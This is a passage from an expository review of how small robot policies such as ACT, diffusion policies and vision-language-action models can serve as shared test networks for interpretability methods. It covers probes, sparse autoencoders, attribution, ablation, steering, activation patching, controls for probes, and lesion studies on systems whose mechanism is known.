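# Small Robot Policies as Model Organisms for Testing Interpretability Methods

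## Robot policies, interpretability methods and the idea of a model organism

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks represent and how they turn inputs into outputs. The field exists because developers don't write the rules a network follows. They design a training process that sets its millions or billions of numerical parameters. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to identify the computations a network performs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) count a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal.

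Interpretability researchers have many methods for explaining networks. A method's explanation might be that a certain direction inside the network represents an object, or that a certain patch of the image drove the decision. In most networks nobody knows the right explanation, so researchers can't check the method's answer, and a wrong explanation can look as good as a right one. Sharkey and colleagues collect cases in which an explanation convinced researchers and later turned out to be false. They also cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some widely used methods produced explanations that did not depend on the model they were supposed to explain.

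A robot policy is a network that turns observations, such as camera images and joint positions, into actions. When a policy runs in a simulator, the simulator can record the position of every object, every contact and whether the task succeeded. Researchers can compare what an interpretability method finds with this record. The record describes the task, not the network's computation, but most language models have no comparable record.

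*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) explains its method using a robot arm that has to pick up a black bowl and place it on a plate. On one attempt, the gripper closes short of the bowl. An observer can see the miss, but not whether the network's estimate of the bowl's position was wrong or the command to close came too early.

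### How a policy comes about and how it runs

In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write a policy as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$ and $A_t$ is the actions the policy produces in response. The observation may contain camera images, the robot's joint state and sometimes a written instruction. The output is often a chunk, which is a sequence of future actions.

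Two routes lead to such a network. In imitation learning, a person or a scripted controller first performs the task many times, and the network learns to reproduce what the expert did. Behaviour cloning, the plainest version, treats this as supervised learning on pairs of observation and action:

$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_{(o,a)} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. If the demonstrator always closed the gripper when the fingers were around the rim of the bowl, training makes a closing command more probable for images of that sort. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. As *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) puts the contrast, it searches for good behaviour by trial and error, with a reward signal as the guide. The reward might be one point whenever the bowl ends up on the plate, and training then favours whatever actions led there.

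A policy is trained on a fixed dataset, but when it runs, its actions affect its later inputs. Each action moves the arm, which changes the next camera image, which in turn determines the next action. A full run of this kind is called a closed-loop rollout. Small errors can build up during a rollout, which roboticists call compounding errors. For example, a gripper that starts a centimetre off produces an image unlike any in the demonstrations. The policy's output for that image may be worse, making the next image even less like the training data. The underlying mismatch between the situations in training and those in use is called covariate shift. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes one standard remedy, in which the learned policy is run, an expert provides the correct action for the states it reached, and the policy is retrained on the enlarged dataset.

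The loop also matters for testing claims about the network. Feeding recorded images through a policy and comparing its actions with the demonstrator's is quick, but *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in closed loop. Similarly, the effect of changing the network's activations may vanish because the policy uses the next image to correct the arm, or it may grow until the robot fails the task, so researchers have to run the robot to find out which happens.

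### From walking controllers to vision-language-action models

The smallest policies in common use are controllers for walking and running. A typical one receives joint angles, joint velocities and the tilt of the body, passes them through two or three layers of a few hundred units each, and outputs a target or a torque for every joint. Researchers usually train it with reinforcement learning in simulation. It uses no camera, so every input has a plain physical meaning.

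Recurrent game agents act on a grid or a screen instead of with a robot arm. Researchers train them on mazes or on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can make it unsolvable with one wrong push. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from one step to the next, so its activations at move twenty can depend on what happened at move three, which makes these agents a natural place to look for plans.

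For manipulation with a real or simulated arm, the standard small policy is the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT). *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) introduced it together with ALOHA, a two-armed robot that a person teaches by moving a second pair of arms. ACT has about 80 million parameters.

1. An image network turns each of four camera pictures, 480 by 640 pixels, into a grid of 15 by 20 cells. Each cell holds a vector of 512 numbers.
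2. The four grids, laid end to end, form a sequence of 1,200 vectors. Two more vectors join them, one for the current joint positions and one for a "style variable" $z$.
3. A transformer encoder mixes the 1,202 vectors. In every layer, an operation called attention gives each position a weighted blend of information from the others.
4. A transformer decoder has one slot for each future time step. Every slot draws on the encoder's output, again through attention, and a small final network converts the slot into 14 target joint positions for the two arms.

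*The Latent That Never Was* (Kang, 2026) tested a version of ACT in which a chunk covers 100 time steps, or 1,400 numbers. At ALOHA's rate of 50 commands per second, each chunk contains two seconds of movement. The robot can carry out the whole chunk before it takes its next observation, in which case one pass through the network may determine the entire closing of the gripper. Alternatively, ACT can predict a new chunk at every step and average all its predictions for the current step, weighting them by $\exp(-m i)$, with $i=0$ for the oldest. The original ACT paper calls this temporal ensembling.

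The style variable needs a word of explanation, because it shows how little an architecture diagram settles. Two people will pick up the same bowl along different paths. During training, an extra encoder compresses each demonstrated chunk into $z$, which should capture such differences, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{mean}\,|a-\hat a| \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid a, o)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

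The first term is the error between the demonstrated actions $a$ and the predicted actions $\hat a$. The second term penalizes the information that $z$ carries, and it grows as the encoder's output $q$ moves away from a fixed normal distribution. When the robot runs, there is no demonstrated chunk to compress, so ACT drops the extra encoder and sets $z$ to zero.

The original paper reported that mean success on two simulated tasks fell from 35.3% to 2% without the extra encoder. Kang repeated the comparison in the original code and could not reproduce the drop, whose cause remains unknown. Over ten pairs of training runs on the original images, policies trained with the encoder did 3.3 percentage points better, with a 95% interval from 7.0 points worse to 13.6 points better. $z$ also did little to help the network reconstruct the demonstrated actions. A part with a clear label and purpose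 may therefore do very little, so its effect has to be tested.

A diffusion policy generates each chunk by starting from pure noise and removing it over several passes, each of which takes the current observation into account. The network learns to do this by predicting the random noise added to demonstrated chunks during training. The resulting policy can follow one of several good options instead of averaging them. If half the demonstrators went round the left of a cup to reach the bowl and half went round the right, a policy that averages their paths may drive straight into the cup. Diffusion Policy, the best-known system of this type, can execute a short first part of the chunk, take a new observation and generate again (*Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, 2026). The repeated passes complicate interpretability research because the same layer yields a different activation at every denoising step.

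A vision-language-action model (VLA) begins as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the internet. Developers then fine-tune it on robot data to output actions and follow written instructions. Some VLAs emit actions as text-like tokens. In others, *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) explains, a smaller transformer called an action expert uses the large network's internal features to generate continuous movements. Kadam and Parsa find that most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters, while a newer group has fewer than 1 billion. ACT, with 80 million, is the smallest of the policies that Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) study in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. The others are SmolVLA (450 million), X-VLA (1 billion), π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 (3 billion each), and OpenVLA-OFT (7 billion).

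### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Both methods start from recorded activations. An activation $h$ is the vector of $d$ numbers that a layer produces for a given input.

A linear probe asks whether a chosen quantity is readable from $h$. Suppose the quantity is the distance from the gripper to the bowl. Researchers run the policy many times, store $h$ at every step and take the true distance $y$ from the simulator. They then fit

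$$\hat y = w^\top h + b$$

by least squares, usually with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression), and measure the error on rollouts that played no part in the fit. For a yes-or-no quantity, such as whether the fingers touch the bowl, a logistic classifier replaces the regression. A low error means that the layer carries information about the distance in a simple form. It does not follow that the policy uses the information. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes succeed even on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses.

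A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start without a list of concepts. The motivation is a hypothesis called superposition: a network may represent far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so that each coordinate mixes several of them. An SAE tries to pull them apart. Its encoder maps $h$ to a longer vector $f$, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ from $f$:

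$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + c), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,u_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each $u_i$ is a direction in activation space, and researchers call it a feature; $f_i$ measures how strongly the feature is on. There are more features than coordinates ($m > d$), often several times more. Training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The reconstruction error trains the SAE to keep the information in $h$, while the sparsity penalty trains it to use few features at a time. Training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $u_i$ long. Developers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each $u_i$ at one, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. A top-k SAE has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest entries of $f$ and sets the rest to zero, so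 the developer chooses the number of active features directly. Grant and colleagues use $k=64$ on robot policies, with dictionaries four or eight times as wide as the layer.

Features come out of training without labels. In language models, people or other models read the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and guess at a common theme. In a simulator, researchers can instead calculate how well a feature matches a recorded fact. Ahmed and colleagues name a feature "gripper near the bowl" only if the gripper is near the bowl almost every time the feature is on (high precision) and the feature is on for a sufficient share of the moments when the gripper is near the bowl (recall). The name must then hold on new episodes.

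Their toy example shows how this could help diagnose a failure. Six features have the values (0.8, 0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0.5) while the arm is still coming down. The active ones stand for the arm approaching the bowl, the gripper closing next and the arm going down next. The feature for "gripper near the bowl" is correctly at zero, so the miss looks like the result of closing the gripper too early. If that feature had been active, a wrong estimate of the bowl's position would have been the better diagnosis. The diagnosis depends on the features being named correctly, and precision and recall show only that a feature correlates with what it is named for.

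### Attribution methods

Attribution methods score how much each part of the input or network contributed to an output. Let $g$ be the command that closes the gripper.

Gradient methods compute $\partial g / \partial x_i$ for each pixel $x_i$, which measures how much the command would change if the pixel changed very slightly. Plotting these values over the image gives a saliency map. Because a gradient describes only tiny changes, the map can be dark at the bowl even when the closing command depends on it. This can happen if the command has already reached its maximum, since small changes to the bowl's pixels may then hardly affect it.

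Occlusion instead makes large changes to the image. The experimenter covers one patch with a grey square, runs the policy again, records the difference in $g$, and repeats this for every patch. The method's main strength is that it is a real experiment on the input. However, no demonstration contained a grey square. Sharkey and colleagues note that perturbations like this take a network outside its training conditions and can cause unusual behaviour, so a large effect may come from the unfamiliar square rather than from hiding the bowl.

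Attention-based attribution uses weights that a transformer already computes, so it takes little extra computation. In ACT, each future time step has a set of attention weights over the 1,202 encoder positions, and the weights on camera cells are easy to draw as a heat map. However, the encoder has already mixed information between positions, so a cell over the bowl may hold information about the plate. Research on language models has found attention patterns misleading often enough that a heat map on its own is weak evidence.

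### Interventions on the network

To learn whether a policy uses something, researchers change it and watch what happens.

Ablation removes a component. Ablating an SAE feature subtracts only that feature's contribution, $h \leftarrow h - f_i u_i$, while ablating a whole layer may mean replacing its output with zeros. If the "gripper closing next" feature causes the gripper to close, then with the feature ablated, the arm should still reach the bowl but fail to grasp it.

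In steering, researchers instead add a multiple of a direction, $h \leftarrow h + c\,u$, or hold a feature at a fixed high value throughout a rollout. They would predict that the gripper closes in empty air, well before it arrives. Ahmed and colleagues compare the effect with that of random features of equal magnitude. Such a control is essential because a hard enough push in any direction will disturb a robot arm.

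Activation patching copies activations from one run into another ($h^{B} \leftarrow h^{A}$). Suppose the bowl is on the left in run A and on the right in run B. If patching a layer in run B makes the arm reach left, that layer carries something that determines where the arm goes. In language models, researchers usually patch a single pass through the network. Grant and colleagues patch a whole rollout, overwriting the chosen layers at every time step with activations recorded in the other run. The test is informative because the camera keeps showing the real scene, so the policy receives one bowl position through its images and another through the patch.

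Barez and colleagues list three questions for any feature that researchers claim to have understood: whether removing it removes the behaviour (necessity), whether activating it alone produces the behaviour (sufficiency), and whether its effect matches the concept without affecting others (specificity). The gripper feature could be necessary but not specific if ablating it also stopped the arm from descending.

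### Two meanings of "model organism"

Biologists return to a few species, such as fruit flies, mice and the bacterium *E. coli*, because decades of shared work have made those species easy to study. Sharkey and colleagues argue that interpretability would also gain from returning to a few networks. When many groups work on one network, they can check new results against old ones and build tools that later experiments rely on. As an example from neuroscience, Sharkey and colleagues cite imaging in mice, which is easier because earlier work suggests which proteins to label to pick out a given type of neuron.

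Interpretability researchers have not agreed on which network should serve as their model organism, as the fruit fly does in biology. Sharkey and colleagues want one that is open source, cheap and easy to use, and representative of a broad range of systems. Its training should be repeatable on open data, and it should exist in several copies that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The usual candidates have been a small transformer that does modular addition and the language model GPT-2, but Sharkey and colleagues say such networks have mostly met only some of these criteria.

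They also see two dangers. Researchers who study model organisms for their own sake may produce true statements about network structure that have no practical use. Researchers who work only on toy models, or on hand-picked subtasks of larger ones, may favor methods that do not carry over to the systems whose safety is in question. They say researchers have practiced "streetlight interpretability", choosing tasks because they were easy to define and study, and that attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well. They advise pursuing the science and engineering goals in parallel.

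In AI safety, "model organism" has a different meaning. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, use it for language models that researchers have fine-tuned to show a specific behaviour, so that others can test whether an interpretability method recovers it. These models are useful because the planted behaviour is known, whereas the fruit fly is useful because so many biologists study it. A small robot policy could serve either purpose. Many laboratories could adopt the same ACT network as a shared reference, or one laboratory could train ACT on altered demonstrations in which the gripper closes early whenever a red cup is in view.

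### The appeal of small policies

The first advantage of a small policy is that it takes little compute to train. In the original paper, ACT took about five hours to train from scratch for each task on a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory. That makes it practical to train the same policy many times, which is useful because results can change from run to run. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE with a different random seed, often fewer than half of its features stay the same. Policies vary between runs as well. When Kang began the check on original images with three pairs of runs, the result favoured the encoder, but the differences varied so widely that seven more pairs were needed, and the final interval included zero. A researcher with a single 7-billion-parameter VLA cannot easily tell whether a result is due to the architecture or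 to chance in one training run.

Simulated policies also have unusually complete records. In the simulated cube task of the original ACT paper, one arm has to touch a cube, lift it and pass it to the other arm, and the evaluation scores each stage. Policies trained on human demonstrations touched the cube in 82% of attempts, lifted it in 60% and transferred it in 50%. Researchers who claim that a feature tracks "cube in gripper" can therefore check it against a label at every time step. They can also restart the simulator from identical positions. In *Smooth Action Chunking via Movement-Primitive Representations for Imitation Learning*, Nomura, Osa and colleagues (2026) run 100 episodes per training seed from a fixed set of starting states, so they can compare two versions of a policy episode by episode.

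The effect of changing a model's activations is also easier to measure in a robot policy than in a language model. If the change moves a simulated arm, the simulator gives the displacement in centimetres, whereas somebody has to judge whether a text changed in the predicted way. Even so, *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) described interpretability work on robotics as scarce compared with the literature on vision and language.

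ACT meets several of the criteria listed by Sharkey and colleagues. Its code and demonstrations are public, it takes little compute to train, and researchers can train it with as many seeds as they want. However, it may not meet their criterion of representativeness. Nomura and colleagues point out that small imitation policies, diffusion policies and VLAs all predict actions in chunks, which is some reason to expect common structure. But ACT learns one task at a time from scratch and receives no instructions, while most of a VLA's network comes from a model trained on internet text and images.

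## What simulator records can and cannot prove about a network

Task truth is what a simulator records about an episode, such as the bowl's position or the moment the fingers touched the rim. Mechanism truth is how the network computed its actions, including which internal numbers, if any, encoded the bowl's position and how later layers turned them into a command. Researchers know the mechanism only if they built it into the network or worked it out afterwards.

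*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses a robot vacuum cleaner as its example. The world $W$ is a living room. A camera turns it into an input $X$, the network turns $X$ into activations $Z$, and the remaining layers turn $Z$ into motor commands $Y$. $M$ is a simplified description of the world, such as the robot's place on a floor plan. By the paper's definition, the network contains $M$ if a simple function, such as a linear one, recovers $M$ from $Z$. A simulator supplies $M$ exactly, and researchers can store $Z$ and $Y$ at every step. They also have the weights, so they can recompute every operation between $Z$ and $Y$, but they still lack a short, true account of those operations in terms of bowls and grippers.

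### Four claims of increasing strength

"The policy represents the bowl" can mean at least four things.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity can be decoded | A linear probe recovers the bowl's position from the third layer | Low error on new episodes, and lower than the same probe reaches on the raw observation or on an untrained network |
| A feature fires selectively | One SAE feature is on when the gripper is near the bowl and off otherwise | High precision and recall on new episodes, including some that break the usual link between the bowl and everything around it |
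| The policy uses the quantity | Changing the encoded position redirects the reach | An intervention with the predicted direction and size of effect, which random changes of equal size do not reproduce |
| The algorithm is known | The policy subtracts the hand's position from the bowl's and moves half the difference | Correct predictions for inputs and interventions that played no part in forming the hypothesis |

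Task truth is enough to test the decoding and selectivity claims, because both are only about how well activations match recorded facts. Testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention, whose effect the simulator can measure. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) argues that even when an SAE reconstructs activations accurately and its features are easy to name, those features may not matter to the task.

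Showing which algorithm a network uses requires much stronger evidence. Li and colleagues call a description causally complete if its value alone determines the output, and they doubt that anyone will find a complete one inside a system like ChatGPT. Sharkey and colleagues point to another test, which is to write a replacement by hand. In 2020 a group led by Cammarata replaced the curve-detecting parts of an image network with simple handcrafted versions.

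The table ranks claims by how much they reveal about the mechanism, but a stronger claim can be true even when a weaker one is false. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors for patches containing objects, yet replacing those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors for those patches flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. As in the final layer of those networks, probes easily decode written instructions in some VLAs, but the actions depend very little on them.

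### A hand, a marker and a goal

A policy small enough to calculate by hand shows how probes and ablations go wrong. A robot hand slides along a rail towards a goal, and in every training episode a coloured marker lies exactly on the goal. One hidden unit, $g$, holds the goal's position. Another, $m$, holds the marker's. The policy moves the hand, at position $x$, by

$$a = 0.5\,(m - x)$$

In an episode where the hand is at 10 cm and the marker and goal are both at 30 cm, the move is 0.5 × (30 − 10) = 10 cm.

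A probe on $g$ recovers the goal's position without error, but nothing downstream depends on $g$, so setting it to zero leaves the move at 10 cm. Shifting only the marker to 40 cm, with the goal still at 30 cm, gives a move of 15 cm, so the policy follows the marker. Inferring from the probe's accuracy that the policy uses the goal's position to choose its move would be a false positive.

Now take a policy that uses whichever unit is larger:

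$$a = 0.5\,(\max(g, m) - x)$$

Zeroing $g$ alone changes nothing, because $m$ is still 30, and zeroing $m$ alone changes nothing either. Zeroing both gives 0.5 × (0 − 10) = −5 cm, so the hand backs away. A researcher who ablates one unit at a time would conclude that the policy needs neither, a false negative.

| Change | Marker-only policy | Larger-of-two policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 cm | 10 cm |
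| Zero the goal unit | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Zero the marker unit | −5 cm | 10 cm |
| Zero both units | −5 cm | −5 cm |
| Move the marker to 40 cm | 15 cm | 15 cm |
| Move the marker to 20 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm |

Moving the marker to 20 cm can identify the algorithm, while moving it to 40 cm shows only that the marker matters, because both policies respond identically. Testing sufficiency also helps. Barez and colleagues score necessity as the share of performance lost when a component is ablated, and sufficiency as the share that remains when only that component is active. With the hand's position left intact, each unit in the larger-of-two policy has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, which is a sign of a spare copy.

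The usual way of fitting probes can also mislead researchers. On the training episodes $g$ and $m$ are identical, so ridge regression gives each a weight of about 0.5. Projecting out that probe's direction removes both units at once. The marker-only policy then moves −5 cm instead of 10 cm, and the researcher credits the "goal direction" with controlling the hand, when the ablation changed the movement only because it also removed the marker.

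Trained networks can also contain spare copies of a quantity. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) studied small sequence models, most with four layers. One task was to track whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits was odd or even. Jiang fitted a probe, projected out its direction, and fitted a new probe to what was left. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case, and in one model accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. The ablation had removed one way of reading the quantity but left the quantity in place, so neither a large drop in performance nor the absence of one could show whether the model needed it.

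Jiang then removed directions one at a time until no linear probe beat chance, or until reaching a limit of 100 out of 128, and deleted the whole set inside the running model. On the bit task and a task that tracks reorderings of three objects, deleting a single direction had reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting random sets of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%.

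This stronger test also has limits. On a task with nested brackets, deleting 100 random directions removed between 31% and 64% of the above-chance accuracy, so the comparison had to use fewer directions. The procedure erases only what a linear probe can find. In one training run, the bit count was no longer linearly readable, but the model still solved the task.

Jiang's check matters for studies that report that a network encodes information it doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that small transformers encode how deeply brackets are nested, with a correlation of 0.67 between the probe's predictions and the true depth. Ablating the probe's subspace did not reduce performance on harder test sets, so the study concludes that the models do not use depth. Unless a probe refitted to the ablated activations fails to recover depth,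 a second copy of that information would explain the result equally well.

### Controls for probes

A probe may succeed for reasons unrelated to what the policy learned, most obviously because the answer was already in the input. A walking controller receives its joint angles directly, so decoding them from a hidden layer shows only that the layer preserves them. Li and colleagues call a representation "learned" only if an equally simple probe cannot read it from the raw observation, and work on Sokoban agents uses similar baselines. The baseline must receive the same history as the network, because two successive positions already determine a velocity. Li and colleagues also cite a theorem by Takens under which a long enough window of partial observations can typically reconstruct the full state of a dynamical system.

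The same problem arises at the output, because ACT produces target joint positions and its last layers must therefore contain the arm's next pose in some form. Li and colleagues call a quantity "emergent" only if an equally simple function could not compute it from the output.

The probe may also have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, which a probe could predict only by memorising the label for each word. They call the gap between accuracy on the real task and on this control task selectivity. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe could therefore have reached its score on the real task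 mostly by memorising.

The control can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy is higher because word identity is easier to read there.

Random labels have drawn two objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" may be a noun or a verb in real text but keeps one label in the control, so the control tests only memorisation and is a poor match for the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran the control on a randomly initialised model and found that accuracy dropped substantially. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, and selectivity does not cleanly separate the two. This is a reason to test probes on untrained networks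 as well as with random labels. In a camera policy, an untrained image network is a hard baseline to beat, because a bright object on the left still produces unusual activations on the left of the grid.

Robot episodes need a different kind of random label, because time is the easiest thing for a probe to memorise. If a scripted demonstrator always touches the bowl near step 80, a probe that reads only elapsed time will predict contact very well. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses the same problem in language models, where a probe could infer a state's position in the text and guess that position's usual outcome. The researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and refitted the probe. Probes fitted to the real labels scored higher than those fitted to shuffled labels by an average of 0.28 in one model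 and 0.26 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The equivalent for a robot is to shuffle contact labels between episodes at the same time step.

Test data should also come from whole episodes excluded from the probe's training set. At 50 commands per second, neighbouring frames are 20 milliseconds apart and nearly identical. If a random split puts one in the training set and the next in the test set, the probe can score well by memorising the scene.

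None of these controls would have exposed the marker as a confound. Its position matches the goal's in every held-out episode, so more data from the same distribution will not separate them. The experimenter has to move one object while holding everything else fixed, which is easy in a simulator. They can restore the saved state, shift the marker by 10 cm without changing the goal, the arm or the lighting, and run the policy again. If the probe's output moves with the marker, the probe was not reading the goal's position. Movement of the hand with the marker would show that the policy uses the marker. The ability to make such isolated changes is a simulated robot's clearest advantage over text, where changing one fact often requires changing the wording as well.

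### Interventions inside the network

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) shows why it helps to compare an intervention with random directions of equal length. Probes found several quantities in a network that solves mazes and other puzzles, but ablating the probes' directions had either a weak effect or one similar to that of random controls.

Equal length is a weak standard because a layer's activations may vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a random direction may be one along which they barely vary. Jiang therefore added random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's, to within 20%. Removing these reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4%, so where removing the probe's direction did lower accuracy, the amount of variation removed could not explain the drop.

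Interventions can also succeed for the wrong reason. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues, who found that changing a subspace can shift the output as if a feature had changed, even though the change acts through a normally dormant pathway. Sharkey and colleagues note that other researchers contest this finding.

The broader danger is that an intervention can produce activations that never occurred in training. Setting $m$ to zero in the marker policy is equivalent to placing the marker at 0 cm, which the formula can handle. A trained network has no such formula, and its later layers learned to handle only the activations that occurred in training. They may respond arbitrarily to anything else. If the arm flails and drops the bowl after an ablation, the ablated feature may have been essential, or the unfamiliar activations may have disrupted the later layers.

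Copying a value from another real episode reduces the risk, since that value has occurred before. If $m$ = 40 comes from an episode with the marker at 40 cm, the predicted move is 15 cm, which random damage is unlikely to produce. The combination of activations may still be new to the network, because the other activations still correspond to a marker at 30 cm.

Researchers can also decide in advance what would invalidate a test. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers steered a language model along a probe's gradient by 0.4 times the length of the activation. A prespecified check on the apparatus failed, so they declared the result uninterpretable either way. Robot studies could adopt similar rules, such as discarding any steering strength at which random directions also make the arm miss the bowl.

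### What running the loop adds, and what it costs

A closed-loop rollout tests a claim about activations against the arm's movement. It can also reveal effects that scoring single outputs would miss. In the maze network, ablating one of its two internal states at every step barely changed the share of correct individual outputs but cut the share of valid paths by 32.5 percentage points.

The loop also distorts the size of an effect. In the marker-only policy, the hand starts at 10 cm and moves to 20, 25 and 27.5 cm. If an intervention adds 4 cm to the first move only, the hand moves to 24, 27 and 28.5 cm. The deviation shrinks from 4 cm to 2 cm to 1 cm, so the final position barely changes. If the intervention adds 4 cm to every move, the hand comes to rest where $0.5\,(30 - x) + 4 = 0$, at 38 cm. That is 8 cm past the marker, twice the amount added to each move.

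Compounding errors can make the distortion much larger. If every step enlarged a deviation by 10%, a 1 cm error would reach 6.7 cm after 20 steps. A success rate does not measure this distortion. Adding 4 cm to every move, zeroing the marker unit, and injecting enough noise each make the hand miss a goal at 30 cm, so all three count as failures. Only the path shows whether the hand settled at 38 cm, as predicted, or wandered.

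One remedy is to measure the first response separately. *The Objective Decides* (2026) does this for networks that predict physical systems. The researchers replace the part of the activations that encodes a conserved quantity with its value from another run, then advance the network by a single step. If the output does not reflect the other run's value, the quantity is present but unused. They accept the result only if two controls, a probe fitted to shuffled labels and a random direction of matched size, both show an effect of about zero. Measuring a single step before running the full rollout would separate the direct effect of a change from the policy's later corrections, though with ACT one step may be a chunk of 100 actions.

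### The microprocessor test

Researchers can also test their methods on a system whose mechanism is already known. Neuroscientists considered this before interpretability researchers did. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged with a hammer and finds that the video card is necessary for video. Brown asks whether anyone understands how the computer works as a result.

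Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a real version. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, down to its 3,510 transistors. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". Engineers know how this chip works at every level, from single transistors to the circuits that add numbers, so mechanism truth was available.

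Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in a simulated microprocessor in turn and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games when disabled, and 186 stopped exactly one. Those 186 implement simple functions such as addition, which one game happened to need during start-up and the others did not. The experiment correctly showed that a game depended on them, but it would be wrong to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors", as the logic of lesion studies suggests.

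Observational methods did no better. Some transistors switched at rates that varied closely with the brightness of the latest pixel, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording show is directly related to that brightness. Reducing the activity of all transistors to six components revealed some that tracked the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but finding them did little to explain how the chip processes information. The methods supported claims about decoding and selectivity, but not about the algorithm.

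The study is limited as a guide to robot policies because the simulator was too slow for actual play. The games only started up, and no action ever affected a later input. Jonas and Kording also acknowledge that lesions would have meant more if they had controlled which code the chip was running. Later writers have mostly accepted the principle of checking methods on a known system and argued about the test system. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) calls the principle "seminal".

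Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, repeated the lesion test on a small network that played Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random actions. Ablating one element at a time produced contradictory results. Silencing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections had little effect on the score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more harm than any other single lesion.

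They resolved it by lesioning many combinations and calculating each element's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all possible orders of removal. Neuron 0 then ranked first. The same calculation works for the larger-of-two policy. Removing the goal unit first has no effect, while removing it after the marker unit lowers the result by 15 cm (from 10 to −5), so its value is 7.5 cm. The marker unit has the same value. In the marker-only policy, the goal unit's value is 0 cm and the marker unit's is 15 cm.

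This method requires a lot of computation. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders of removal. With the same number of orders, an SAE with 4,096 features, eight times ACT's layer width, would require about four million different ablations, each with at least one rollout.

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) questions whether methods should be tested on systems whose algorithms are already known. Trained networks resemble brains more than a chip does, and nobody knows their algorithms in advance. Lindsay considers this lack of knowledge an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may steer a method towards it, and because hand-picked test systems favour the simple mechanisms people already expect. On this view, the test of a method is whether it suggests a mechanism nobody had thought of and new experiments confirm it.

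Small robot policies suit that programme well because the experiments are quick and the predictions are physical. But confirmed predictions don't establish which algorithm a policy uses, since different algorithms can pass the same test, as both policies did when the marker moved to 40 cm. They also don't show that an explanation is complete. A method that finds half of a mechanism can keep making correct predictions about that half, and nobody can count what it missed without an independent list of the parts.

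## Networks whose mechanism is known in advance

Jonas and Kording could check their methods because engineers had designed the chip. Researchers can also make neural networks whose workings they know, by inventing the features that make up the activations, deriving the weights from a program, or training a network to follow a given circuit. If a method gives wrong answers on such a network, its answers about a robot policy deserve less trust. Right answers are weaker evidence about how well the method will work on a robot policy, because most of these networks are much simpler than those trained in the usual way.

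### Synthetic features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each one the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones, neither of which is known for a real network.

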